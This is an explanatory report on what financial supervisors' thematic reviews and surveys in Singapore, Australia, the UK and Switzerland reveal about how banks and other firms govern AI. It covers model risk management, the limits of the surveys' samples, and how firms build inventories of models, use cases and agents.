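# What Financial Regulators' Reviews Show About How Firms Oversee AI

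## Financial supervisors and what they expect of firms that use AI

A financial supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks, insurers, lenders, investment advisers and pension funds follow the rules and manage their risks. Supervisors grant licences, publish their expectations, demand information, inspect firms and penalise breaches. In recent years, supervisors in several countries have used these powers to examine how firms oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Their reports describe registers, committees, tests and lapses that outsiders rarely see, because supervisors can require firms to hand over internal records.

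AI in this setting covers much more than chatbots. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) uses the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a paper on the practices of selected banks, lists uses such as flagging suspicious transactions, estimating how many borrowers will repay their loans early and forecasting cash withdrawals from ATMs. Much of this is routine statistics, and banks were doing a good deal of it before ChatGPT.

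### Conduct and prudential supervision

Conduct supervision covers how a firm treats its customers, including whether it tells the truth about its products, sells suitable ones and makes fair decisions. Prudential supervision covers the firm's safety, including whether it holds enough capital and can keep running when something breaks. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants can fail on either count. If the scores are too low for one group, the bank refuses loans to applicants who would have repaid, or charges them more, and it may barely notice. The bank loses money when the scores are too high and it lends to people who cannot repay.

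Australia divides supervision of firms' conduct and financial soundness between two bodies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) handles conduct, so its review of 23 licensed firms, *Beware the gap* (2024), deals with harm to consumers, such as discrimination, false information and marketing that exploits people's behavioural biases. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, who run the country's pension funds. In a letter to the industry about AI, APRA (2026) asked for credible fallbacks wherever AI supports a critical operation, and for plans in case an important AI supplier fails. The two bodies' responsibilities overlap. A large Australian bank answers to both, and APRA's letter also touches on bias and on effects on customers.

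The United Kingdom has a similar split, between the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. In Singapore, MAS does both jobs and is also the central bank. The United States divides supervision among many agencies. Three of them, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had to act jointly to revise their guidance on banks' models, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the revision.

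### How supervisors find things out

A thematic review is a study of one subject across several firms. The supervisor chooses the firms, asks each the same questions, reads their policies and records, often interviews staff, and usually publishes the patterns without naming anyone. ASIC, for example, collected details of 624 use cases from 23 firms and then met 12 of the firms. A use case is one or more AI models applied to a specific purpose, such as predicting loan defaults.

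A survey can reach many more firms, but it relies on what they say about themselves. The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years. Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank, wrote to ministers that the fourth survey would follow in 2026. They also described roundtables at which firms discuss AI with officials. The roundtables give supervisors useful opinions and early warnings, but they don't involve any inspection.

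In an examination, supervisors study one firm in depth. They can trace a single model through its files and question the people who approved it, but the findings normally stay between the firm and its supervisor. An enforcement case starts from a suspected breach of the law, usually makes the firm's name and particular facts public, and can end in a penalty. APRA intends to combine reviews of individual firms, thematic work and talks with AI suppliers, and has warned that it will take enforcement action, where appropriate, against firms that fail to control their AI risks. Because examinations are mostly confidential, a small number of public cases is weak evidence that examiners have found no problems.

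### Model risk management and the three lines of defence

Much of what supervisors now ask about AI comes from model risk management, an older practice in which firms use rules and checks to limit harm from models that are wrong or misused. Banks have long relied on statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and calculate the capital they must hold, and a faulty model can cost a bank a great deal before anyone notices. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), the three US agencies point out that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

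The agencies break model risk into inherent risk, exposure and purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Exposure is the amount of business that depends on the model's output, such as the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is used for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally rank as riskier than others. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's materiality, and more material models warrant stricter oversight. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This definition suits a prudential supervisor, but it largely leaves out harm to an applicant whom a model wrongly turns down. MAS found that banks in Singapore also count harm to customers when they rate their AI.

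The checks depend on what the US agencies call effective challenge, which is criticism of a model by people with the expertise to find its faults, the independence to report them and enough standing in the firm to get something changed. Effective challenge is missing if the head of lending can overrule a gifted analyst, or if a powerful committee cannot follow the mathematics. In its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set the aim that banks should treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. The principles cover banks that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models.

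Large financial firms commonly organise this challenge as three lines of defence. The business unit that builds or uses the model is the first line and owns the risk. The risk and compliance functions are the second line. They set standards and usually include the people who test models independently. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the first two are doing their jobs. According to the Federal Reserve, an auditor would not normally rebuild or revalidate a credit model, but would check whether the validation was rigorous and whether staff followed the policy. APRA expects both risk staff and auditors to have the skills and tools to assess AI themselves; without these, they have to rely on what the developers tell them.

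### One credit-scoring model from first record to retirement

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which loan applicants will default. It trains the model on past loans, using each borrower's income and debts to predict whether they defaulted or repaid. The model then scores each new applicant, and the bank lends only to those who score above a minimum and meet some other rules. The steps that follow draw mainly on practices that MAS singled out as good. Their order matters because a model that nobody records gets no risk rating, and a model without a rating may go live without an independent test.

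The bank enters the model in its AI inventory, the central record of where it uses AI. The entry gives the model's purpose, type and output, the systems that feed it or depend on it, any use of personal data, and the names of its owner, developers and validators. It also defines the approved scope. For example, approval for personal loans in Singapore does not cover Malaysia, where the borrowers and the data differ.

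**Rating.** Next the bank rates the model's risk materiality, meaning how much harm this use of AI could do. Most of the banks in Singapore considered the impact of a failure on the bank and on others, how complex the model is, and how much the bank relies on it. A credit model will nearly always rate high on impact. Reliance is lower if a loan officer weighs the model's score against other evidence, and higher if the score alone decides the application. The rating determines how thorough the later checks have to be.

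Developers test the model on loans that were not in its training data, because a complex model can fit its training examples too closely and then perform badly on new applicants, which is called overfitting. They also check whether they can explain a refusal and whether the model treats different groups fairly. Most of the banks made developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and some also required them to build the simpler one to show how much accuracy the complexity adds. The model then goes through independent validation, in which people who neither built it nor gain from its approval review the data, method and results, and agree with the developers on how to fix any problems.

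The bank approves both the model and the arrangements for its use. Before launch, staff confirm that the version going live is the one the validators reviewed, that users understand its limits and that a backup exists. For a high-risk model, the bank may first run a trial on a small number of real applications. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation ends. In that case, they look for the bank to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely, and to be open with the people who rely on it.

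Once a model is in use, a person usually takes some part in its decisions. Firms call this having a "human in the loop", but ASIC found that they used the phrase for very different roles, from making each decision using the model's output to testing the model from time to time. For the credit model, it matters who sees the borderline and disputed cases, what that person knows besides the score, and whether they can overrule it.

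The bank then monitors the model for drift, a change over time in the data or in the model's behaviour that can make the model less reliable. A new kind of borrower may start to apply, or a recession may weaken the link between a steady job and repayment. Because defaults take months to appear, the bank can't rely only on counting mistakes, so it also compares current applicants and scores with those from the time of validation. It sets thresholds in advance, some as early warnings and others to show when the model needs to be retrained or rebuilt.

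Whenever the bank changes the model, it has to decide how much earlier work to repeat. Retraining on newer loans may need only a performance check, while a different model design may need full validation and a new approval. The bank keeps old versions so that it can go back to one. If a supplier provides the model, the contract should require the supplier to announce changes, since otherwise the scores may shift without anyone at the bank knowing why.

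A bank eventually retires a model because it has drifted too far, something better exists, or nobody can explain it. The bank then has to find every system that still uses the model's scores, move each to a replacement or a manual process, and correct the inventory. Retirement is easy to neglect, and APRA lists it among the steps that firms control weakly. One lender that ASIC reviewed kept using a credit model for several months after an internal report described it as a black box, then replaced it with a simpler one.

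### Predictive models, generative AI and agents

The credit model is a predictive model, which makes it comparatively easy to oversee because its estimates can be checked against what later happens. The bank can wait to see which borrowers default and then work out how often the model was wrong.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and often there is no single right answer to compare it with. MAS explained that a bank may need experts to write good summaries of real customer complaints as a standard for testing how well a system summarises them. Even then, the bank cannot foresee every wording a customer might use. The system may also invent facts, and the bank has typically bought the underlying model from a supplier that discloses little about its training or testing. The person in charge therefore has to rely much more on samples and judgement than on an error rate.

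An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Its overseers must judge its output and also control which records it can open, which steps it can take without approval, and who can stop it. Reviewing the output afterwards may be too late if, for example, the agent has already made a payment. APRA found that firms' systems for managing identities and access had not yet adjusted to non-human users. In Singapore, CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) described agents that review documents, draft assessments and tailor information to clients, and a proposal for more safety checks before such an agent carries out a task. The US agencies left generative AI and agents out of their 2026 guidance as too new and fast-changing, and referred banks to their general risk management instead.

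### Technology-neutral rules

Most of these supervisors apply technology-neutral rules to AI, meaning duties that bind a firm whatever tools it uses. ASIC has explained how several such duties apply to AI, and it can bring a case under any of them without a law specific to AI. An Australian licensee must provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", so a model that discriminates, or whose decisions the firm cannot explain, may put the firm in breach. The ban on misleading statements applies when a firm relies on a chatbot's words to sell a product. A firm that outsources a function remains responsible for it, even if the supplier reveals little, and directors' duty of care extends to the use of AI.

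Rules of this kind do not go out of date with each generation of models. They also avoid arguments about whether logistic regression, a standard statistical method in credit scoring, counts as AI. Breeden and Woods reported that most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, although respondents to a 2022 discussion paper had said that live guidance or examples of best practice could help. The roundtable views are weak evidence that the present rules are enough, because firms have an obvious interest in light rules.

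A general duty leaves each firm to work out what the duty requires of a particular AI system, and many have not done so. Most of the firms that APRA studied in late 2025 recognised that existing standards covered AI, but few had working controls for applying those standards to it, and firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology". APRA is still considering whether it needs further policy. The Bank of England is keeping its approach under review, and in 2024 ASIC supported an Australian government proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk uses of AI.

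Singapore has moved to AI-specific guidance. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Each firm is to apply the guidelines' principles in proportion to its risks. The guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, so the last expectations will apply more than four years after MAS's mid-2024 review of banks. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about what additional guidance on AI agents would be useful.

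## How the reviews were done and what they can show

Outside the United States, most of the public evidence on how financial firms oversee AI comes from three supervisory reviews, by MAS, ASIC and APRA, and from a few surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents the third survey that the Bank ran with the FCA, and the 2026 report of the same name presents the fourth. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers firms, their AI suppliers and regulators worldwide.

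| Source | Date of evidence | Who took part | Method | Purpose | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | December 2023, with meetings in June 2024 | 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and advisers | Written answers, documents, a list of 624 use cases, meetings with 12 firms | Understand AI that affects consumers and how firms manage its risks | October 2024 |
| MAS, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* | Mid-2024 | Selected banks, number undisclosed | Thematic review | Gather good practices to share | December 2024 |
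| APRA | Late 2025 | Selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees, number undisclosed | Close study of each firm | Assess AI risks, publish common weaknesses and expectations | April 2026 |
| Bank of England and FCA, third survey | 2024 | 118 firms | Questionnaire | Track use and governance of AI | November 2024 |
| Bank of England and FCA, fourth survey | July 2026 | 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version | Voluntary questionnaire | Track use and governance of AI | October 2026 |
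| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 financial firms, 146 AI suppliers, 130 regulators | Voluntary online questionnaires | Compare adoption, effects and risks worldwide | April 2026 |

### What ASIC counted

ASIC described its method more fully than the other two supervisors, which makes the method's limits easier to see. It stated that its sample was not representative. It chose the 23 firms it thought most likely to be using AI, based on their business models and information it had gathered, but two of them reported no AI that affected consumers.

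ASIC also left out back-office functions, investment and trading, and models that firms use to comply with laws other regulators administer. Its finding that firms mostly used AI cautiously therefore applies to areas such as lending, insurance claims, marketing and customer service, but not to trading. The British surveys include operations and IT, which is the largest area of use in both the 2024 and 2026 results.

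The total of 624 use cases is probably too low, because ASIC generally counted each line in the firms' lists as one use case, and some of the larger firms put several on one line. Three firms reported more than 100 use cases each, so together they account for at least 303, nearly half of the total. The 11 firms with fewer than six use cases contributed at most 45.

A percentage of use cases and a percentage of firms can give very different impressions, because firms with more use cases count for more in the first. ASIC found that 57% of use cases were less than two years old or still in development. A few firms with many new use cases could have produced that figure even if most of the others had launched nothing new. ASIC also reported that 61% of firms planned to use more AI, and that figure counts each firm once, whatever its size.

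Growth over time is also hard to measure from the list. The firms reported 45 use cases launched in 2020, 42 in 2021, 86 in 2022 and 136 in 2023. The list omits models retired before December 2023, so it undercounts launches in the earlier years. Retirements are unlikely to explain much of the increase from 2022 to 2023, since few firms would scrap a model within a year or so of building it.

### Answers, documents and outcomes

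A firm answering questions from its own supervisor has a reason to make itself look well run. It may also give wrong answers by mistake, because it can't report AI that it hasn't found. ASIC could not establish what kind of model was used in 13% of the use cases then in operation, because some firms withheld the detail as commercially sensitive and others had never learned it from their suppliers.

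How a supervisor asks a question also affects the answer. When ASIC asked firms to list the risks of each use case, very few mentioned algorithmic bias (systematic errors that produce unfair outcomes, for example for one group of customers). When ASIC asked about bias directly, more firms indicated that they had considered it. They may have been reminded of work they had done, or they may have given a convenient answer.

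Surveys rely heavily on prompts such as lists of options. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA gave firms a list of 16 governance arrangements and asked which ones they used for AI. More than half of the firms ticked nine or more, and 84% of those using AI said that someone was accountable for their AI framework. The 84% figure does not distinguish between firms where that person is a director who studies the firm's AI every month and firms where that person is only a name on an organisation chart.

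Firms' admissions of weakness are more credible than their claims of good practice, because few firms would invent a weakness to please a supervisor. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The 46% is probably a minimum, because the survey did not test anyone's knowledge and some of the firms that claimed complete understanding may have overrated themselves.

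Documents provide a partial check on what firms say. ASIC collected policies and internal papers as well as answers, and it found policies that stated a principle with no sign that staff applied it. It also found an internal report describing one lender's credit model as a black box, which a questionnaire would probably not have revealed. But documents only contain what someone chose to write down, so a careful firm that keeps poor records can look worse than a careless firm that uses a good template.

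ASIC did not test how consumers fared under any model. It found that some firms verifying customers' identities with models developed overseas had not considered whether the models might fail more often for some groups of Australians. But it did not compare how often genuine customers in each group failed the check, which would be needed to find out whether that was happening. APRA's letter also describes controls and gives no measurements of losses or harm. These reviews are evidence of how well prepared firms were, but preparation is only loosely tied to results, because a firm's policies and bias testing do not determine whether its models treat people fairly.

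### Two firms out of 23

ASIC judged that governance lagged behind the use of AI at two of the 23 firms it reviewed, or 8.7%. We can't conclude from this that about 9% of all Australian financial firms have the problem.

Suppose that ASIC had drawn the 23 firms by lot from the whole industry. Chance alone could still have produced a sample with unusually many or unusually few lagging firms. A 95% confidence interval allows for this by giving the range of industry-wide rates that fit reasonably well with the result. If p is the true share of lagging firms, the probability of finding two or fewer in a random sample of 23 is

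(1 − p)²³ + 23p(1 − p)²² + 253p²(1 − p)²¹

The three terms are the probabilities of finding none, one and two. Their sum falls to 2.5% when p is about 28%, so ASIC's low count would be unlikely if the true rate were higher. The probability of finding two or more falls to 2.5% when p is about 1%. The interval therefore runs from roughly 1% to 28%. Even with a properly random sample of this size, ASIC could not have distinguished a rare lapse from one that affects more than a quarter of the industry.

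Even this wide interval does not apply, because ASIC chose the firms deliberately. The formula accounts for chance in random sampling, but not for a supervisor's reasons for picking one firm over another. Those reasons could have raised or lowered the rate. Firms that use a lot of AI have more to control and may fall behind more easily, but they also tend to be larger and have more risk staff. A sample of 230 firms chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

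The count of lagging firms also depends on the date of the review and on what ASIC judged to be lagging. Of the fourteen firms that planned to use more AI, thirteen were still improving their governance or planning to, and only one appeared to have improved it before expanding. A year later, the number of lagging firms could have been zero or ten.

A deliberately chosen sample can still support some conclusions. ASIC established that the problem existed at two firms, and its account of one firm explains how it arose. That firm had no AI strategy, AI policies or risk ratings, but planned to expand anyway for fear of being "left behind". None of the 23 firms appeared to have specific arrangements for customers to contest decisions involving AI. Such arrangements were probably also rare among firms that used less AI, because ASIC had picked likely AI users, which had more reason than most to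 set them up.

### "Most banks" and "few entities"

MAS reported that most banks had updated their governance structures, policies and processes to deal with AI. APRA reported that few entities had put AI governance into practice, few had continuous monitoring, and few had tested plans to replace a critical AI supplier. A reader comparing the two reports might conclude that Singapore's banks were far ahead of Australia's largest financial firms.

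Much of the contrast probably comes from the supervisors' different aims. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, MAS said its objective was to gather good practices to share with the industry. APRA presented its letter as a summary of common weaknesses and of what it expects. ASIC wrote that "only 12" of its 23 firms had AI policies, guidance or checklists that referred to fairness or a related idea. A supervisor could truthfully report the same result as most firms having them or nearly half lacking them, depending on whether it was looking for good practices or weaknesses.

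The contrast is also smaller when the two supervisors describe the same step. MAS found that most banks had adopted principles for using AI responsibly, but only "some" had linked them to specific controls and the staff responsible for those controls. APRA's firms likewise accepted its standards more often than they applied them. The reviews don't show whether "some" in Singapore is a larger share than "few" in Australia, because neither supervisor gave counts or even said how many firms it studied. If MAS reviewed only six banks, for example, "most" could mean four.

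The samples also differed. MAS looked only at banks, which have long managed the risks of statistical models. APRA also included insurers and superannuation trustees but did not report the sectors separately, so its banks may have done better than the overall findings in its letter. Firm size does not help explain APRA's weaker results, because APRA chose from the largest firms, which can best afford specialists.

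More than a year also passed between the two reviews. In mid-2024, MAS found that banks were at an early stage of using generative AI, mostly to help staff work faster. By late 2025, the firms APRA reviewed were trialling or introducing AI in loan processing, claims and software engineering. APRA found that risk staff and auditors struggled particularly with AI agents, automated decisions and code written with AI. APRA could therefore have been disappointed in 2025 by the same controls that impressed MAS in 2024.

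Firms in the two countries may also differ in how they oversee AI. MAS agreed principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency with the industry in 2018, and in 2019 began working with a group of firms on methods for applying them. Singapore's banks therefore had years of preparation aimed specifically at AI, while APRA has relied on general standards. Measuring the effect of this difference would require asking similar firms in both countries the same questions at about the same time, which none of these reviews did. The reviews' different purposes are enough to explain most of the contrast in wording, and their samples and dates could explain the rest.

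### The British surveys

The Bank of England and the FCA published the results of their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a British technology news site, reported that 86% of the responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The Bank and the FCA warned against comparing the surveys directly, because the respondents and the scope had changed.

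The warning matters because a change in who replies can itself raise the headline figure. In 2024, 95% of the insurers that responded used AI, against 57% of the firms that run financial market infrastructure, such as exchanges. A survey of only these two groups, in equal numbers, would find that 76% of firms used AI. If insurers made up three-quarters of the next survey, the figure would be about 86%, even if no firm had changed anything. The actual surveys covered more sectors, and much of the reported growth is surely real, but the headline figures cannot show how much of it came from a change in who replied.

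Taking part in the survey was voluntary. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a law firm's note urging clients to respond, gave the closing date as 31 July. Firms with AI projects have more to report and may be keener to reply, so the survey probably overstates how widely the industry uses AI. It may also overstate good governance, since a firm that cannot say what AI it has is likely to be put off by a long questionnaire about it.

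Some of the most quotable results are based on small numbers of firms. Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey answered the detailed questions on AI agents. Of these, 80%, or about 84 firms, had deployed agents. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents is about two firms. If one more such firm had taken part, the reported rate would have risen by half, and two more would have doubled it.

According to DIGIT, 94% of respondents to the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Someone quoting the survey could therefore make these firms' oversight look strong or weak by choosing which answer to cite.

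The FCA has two other sources of evidence. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports on the FCA's contact with about 140 firms during 2025 about cyber threats and emerging technology. *AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervisory work, engagement with the industry and the FCA's AI Lab, a set of programmes for firms developing AI.

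One of these programmes gives firms computing power and data, and another lets them test AI in real conditions under the regulator's supervision, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). Other firms can learn what good practice looks like from the AI Lab's examples. But the examples are a poor guide to how common good practice is, because firms that volunteer for such tests are willing to show their work to a regulator.

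### The Cambridge survey and evidence from elsewhere

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gathered its answers through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn. Of the 352 financial firms that replied, 203 were fintechs (newer firms built around technology) and 149 were traditional institutions. More than a third had 50 or fewer employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. The centre warned that participation was voluntary, that the answers were self-assessments and that smaller institutions made up a relatively high share of respondents.

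Its results show a pattern similar to that in the supervisors' reviews. Although 81% of the firms were adopting AI at some level, about two-thirds did not monitor it for bias or discrimination. Half had adopted methods for explaining what their models do, while 79% of the regulators called explainability critical or important to their objectives.

The agreement between APRA and the Cambridge centre gives the finding some support because they reached firms in different ways. APRA picked large institutions that it already had power over. The centre heard mostly from smaller firms, in confidence, and could not punish anyone for a frank answer. Its survey was mainly about adoption, effects and risks, but the gap between use and control appeared there too. This makes it less likely that the gap appeared only because supervisors were looking for weaknesses.

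The two-thirds figure on bias includes both firms that had no need to monitor for it and firms that neglected to, in unknown proportions. The most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey were internal, such as automating processes and presenting data. A small payments firm that uses AI only to write software, for example, has little reason to check for discrimination between customers.

Sixty per cent of the traditional institutions counted the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI, compared with 42% of the regulators. Firms tend to describe their own controls too favourably when they report on themselves, but they still seem willing to report worries about the technology.

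Supervisors elsewhere have also published principles. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* mentions two sets from 2019, one by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and one by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank. Both address many of the same topics as Singapore's, including fairness, accountability and transparency. These principles are aims for firms rather than findings, and they include no evidence of how many firms have achieved them.

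### How the evidence ages

Regulators published the reviews and surveys about three to ten months after gathering the evidence. ASIC took the longest. Its October 2024 report used a list of use cases from December 2023. The fourth British survey was published about three months after it closed. Readers keep citing the figures for years after publication.

In ASIC's list, generative AI made up 5% of the use cases in operation and 22% of those in development. In the 2026 British survey, it made up 56% of all reported AI systems. The difference suggests that most of the AI ASIC examined was of a kind that no longer dominates. It is not a growth rate, because the figures come from different countries and ASIC left out back-office work, where staff now use generative AI heavily. Checks that suited a model for predicting loan defaults may be of little use for a system that drafts letters to customers.

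An old review almost certainly understates how much generative AI firms use today. The current state of governance is harder to guess, because controls may have improved since the review or fallen further behind. About half the firms in ASIC's review had already updated their risk policies for AI, and many said they were doing more. The closest follow-up is APRA's study two years later, which covered some of the same Australian industries, though not necessarily the same firms. APRA found that governance had still not kept pace with adoption.

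## Finding and recording every use of AI

A firm cannot rate, test or monitor AI that it does not know it has, so oversight starts with an AI inventory. APRA expects the firms it supervises to keep an inventory of both AI tools and use cases. In Singapore, most of the banks that MAS reviewed in 2024 already had one. According to Digital Policy Alert's online timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first stage of Singapore's new guidelines covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle.

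Supervisors in Australia and Switzerland have nevertheless found firms that struggled to produce a complete list. The trouble often starts with the word "AI".

### Deciding what counts as AI

A firm needs to define AI before it asks its departments what AI they use, or each will apply its own definition. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* notes that even the OECD's widely accepted definition leaves considerable ambiguity. Most of the banks in Singapore started from the definition of a model in their existing rules and extended it to cover AI. Some looked for uncertainty in the output. A model that estimates the chance of default can be wrong even when it works as designed, unlike a program that adds up a customer's balances. This test also covers ordinary statistical models, but that does little harm because they need checking too.

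ASIC defined AI broadly because models that firms have used for many years can harm consumers. Its definition covered generative AI and "advanced data analytics", meaning sophisticated techniques that go beyond traditional business reporting to make predictions or recommendations. A firm that defines AI more narrowly will leave older models off its list of AI uses.

FINMA (2024), Switzerland's financial supervisor, gave inventories and risk classification their own heading in its findings on AI. According to the law firm Oberson Abels' summary, *FINMA Guidance 08/2024 Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024), some Swiss institutions defined AI narrowly and some had difficulty ensuring that their inventories were complete. A firm that defines AI narrowly may consider its inventory complete even though it omits much of what a supervisor would want to see.

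The definition also determines how much work a team has to do, because once a tool counts as a model, its users may have to document it and wait for validators. In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman held a private roundtable for heads of model risk management from ten banks and building societies. They debated what counts as a model and discussed the incentives to classify or declassify tools to manage the burden of controls. The team that wants to use a tool therefore shouldn't make the final decision on whether it is AI. At the banks in Singapore, the function that controls model risk often decided doubtful cases, and some banks had built portals to help staff classify their tools consistently.

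Some exclusions are sensible. Participants in Oliver Wyman's roundtable observed that simple aids such as grammar correction may fall outside current definitions of a model. A firm that leaves them out should write the exclusion down so that two departments do not treat the same tool differently. The exclusion should specify the use as well as the product, because a tool that is harmless enough when it tidies up internal emails could change the meaning of a letter that rejects an insurance claim.

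### Deciding what counts as one entry

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates customers' incomes from their transactions. The lending team uses it to check loan applications, the collections team to set repayment plans, and the marketing team to choose who receives credit card offers. A list of models would have one entry for it, while a list of use cases would have three. The list of use cases is more useful for judging harm, because an estimate that is too high could lead the lending team to approve a loan the customer can't afford, but the marketing team only to waste a leaflet. If the model turns out to be faulty, though, the bank also needs to see at once that all three teams depend on it.

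A good inventory links models to use cases. MAS found that banks typically kept AI models in their regular model inventories and added tags or fields for AI. One bank had also built an inventory of AI use cases, which drew on its model inventory and on its records of data, technology and operational controls. This let the bank see how each AI model was connected to its other assets and controls.

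ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms and service providers in Asia, objected that MAS's draft guidelines used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. The complaint is fair, because a supervisor learns very little from comparing one bank's count of models with another's count of use cases.

General-purpose tools are harder to record. A bank may buy a single chat assistant for 5,000 employees, who use it for thousands of tasks. A single entry for the assistant would miss the claims handler who has started asking it which claims look suspicious, but an entry for every question would be impractical. A workable compromise is to record the assistant once, with a list of permitted uses, and to require a separate entry when a team makes it a regular step in a process or relies on it for something that affects customers.

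MAS's draft drew a similar line between AI that is integrated into a business process and AI that is not. ASIFMA replied that it was unclear whether uses the draft excluded, such as summarising research, could also be left out of the inventory. It also suggested treating any tool that can generate content for clients as part of the business process. Wherever a firm draws the line, some uses will cross it over time. An analyst who uses AI summaries to save time in March may have stopped reading the original documents by June, without anyone making a decision that would prompt a new inventory entry.

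AI agents make it even harder to define what counts as one entry in an inventory. ASIFMA asked whether firms would have to list agents separately when they run on the same AI system, and warned that this could make an inventory unmanageable. This question already matters in practice, because four in five of the firms that completed the full British survey in 2026 had deployed agents.

A bank might buy one language model and build a platform for agents on top of it. Its mortgage team could then set up one agent to collect an applicant's documents, another to check them and a third to write to the applicant. The bank could reasonably record this as one model, one platform, three agents or one mortgage process. An inventory that lists only the platform would not show that an agent writes to customers. Listing the three agents without their connections would show that, but not that the third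 could send a wrong letter because the first misread a document.

An agent may also start several others to handle parts of a task and shut them down minutes later, so a register that staff update monthly would never include them. An agent's role can change while its name and model stay the same. If the bank lets the document-collecting agent edit customer records as well as read them, the agent can do much more damage, but a register organised by model would show no change.

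The mortgage process is probably the best unit to record in the inventory. Its entry would name the person responsible and list the model, the agents and the actions each agent may take. Temporary agents would be bound by the limits of the agent that started them. The bank would reopen the entry whenever an agent was given a new permission. This keeps the inventory manageably short, though the bank would still need detailed logs to work out which agent did what.

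### Declarations and searches

Once a firm has settled its definition and unit, it can ask each department what AI it uses. Many firms turn this into an attestation, a signed statement by a manager that the department's list is complete. Attestations cost little and identify who gave the answer, but managers can only attest to uses they know about. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who thinks of AI as chatbots will truthfully say that the department has none, even if it relies on a model to rank sales leads. A better question is whether any system scores, ranks, predicts, recommends or drafts.

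The firm then has to look for uses of AI that nobody declared. Its technology staff can search network traffic for connections to AI services, code for AI libraries, and bills for computing power. Its purchasing staff can check contracts and software licences. Each search will miss some uses. For example, purchasing records omit free tools, and network logs omit what employees do on their own phones. ASIFMA asked MAS whether it expected automated discovery tools, manual attestations or a combination based on risk. The combination is safer for any sizeable firm, because a search can find a tool but usually cannot show what staff use it for.

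AI is hardest to find in purchased software. A firm may have bought a document management system years before the supplier added an AI feature that summarises documents. Because the firm bought nothing new, nobody asked the questions that a purchase would prompt. APRA noted that suppliers increasingly embed AI in software, platforms and developer tools. According to Oberson Abels, FINMA found that it is difficult to tell whether purchased applications contain AI. Firms can ask their suppliers, but some suppliers disclose few details.

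There is disagreement over how far firms should trace AI use through their suppliers. ASIFMA wanted MAS to limit its guidelines to AI that a firm itself procures, and to leave out AI that suppliers use in delivering some other service, since nearly every supplier will soon use some. A bank would then not have to record that its caterer uses a chatbot to plan menus. But an insurer would also not have to record that an outside claims handler uses AI to assess its customers' claims, which is harder to defend. It seems better to decide what to record by the AI's effect on the firm's customers and operations than by who bought the software.

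### What an entry records

MAS listed the details that banks generally kept about each AI. The right-hand column below gives a practical use for each group of fields.

| What banks recorded | What it helps the bank do |
|---|---|
| Purpose, description, model type and output | Understand what the AI does and choose suitable tests |
| Approved scope of use and jurisdiction | Notice when staff use the AI for something nobody approved |
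| Systems that feed it and systems that depend on it | Trace how far an error could spread |
| Status, risk materiality rating, and approvals for validation and deployment | Check that the required steps came before launch |
| Requirements for responsible AI, and any waivers from normal policy | Find exceptions that have outlived their reason |
| Use of information that identifies people | Apply privacy rules |
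| Owners, sponsors, users, developers and validators | Know whom to call, and check that nobody validated their own work |
| For bought AI: provider, model version, endpoints used, and sometimes other details from the developer | Find every use affected by a supplier's fault or update |

An endpoint is the address at which the bank's systems connect to a supplier's model. This detail matters when a supplier announces that it is closing an endpoint, because the bank then has to find everything that will stop working.

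The owner's name is the most important one in an entry. The owner should be someone in the business who relies on the AI and has the authority to stop using it. A developer can fix a model but usually can't decide that the lending department will go without it for a week. Firms also need to name a new owner when the old one changes jobs, or the register will slowly fill with the names of people who have left.

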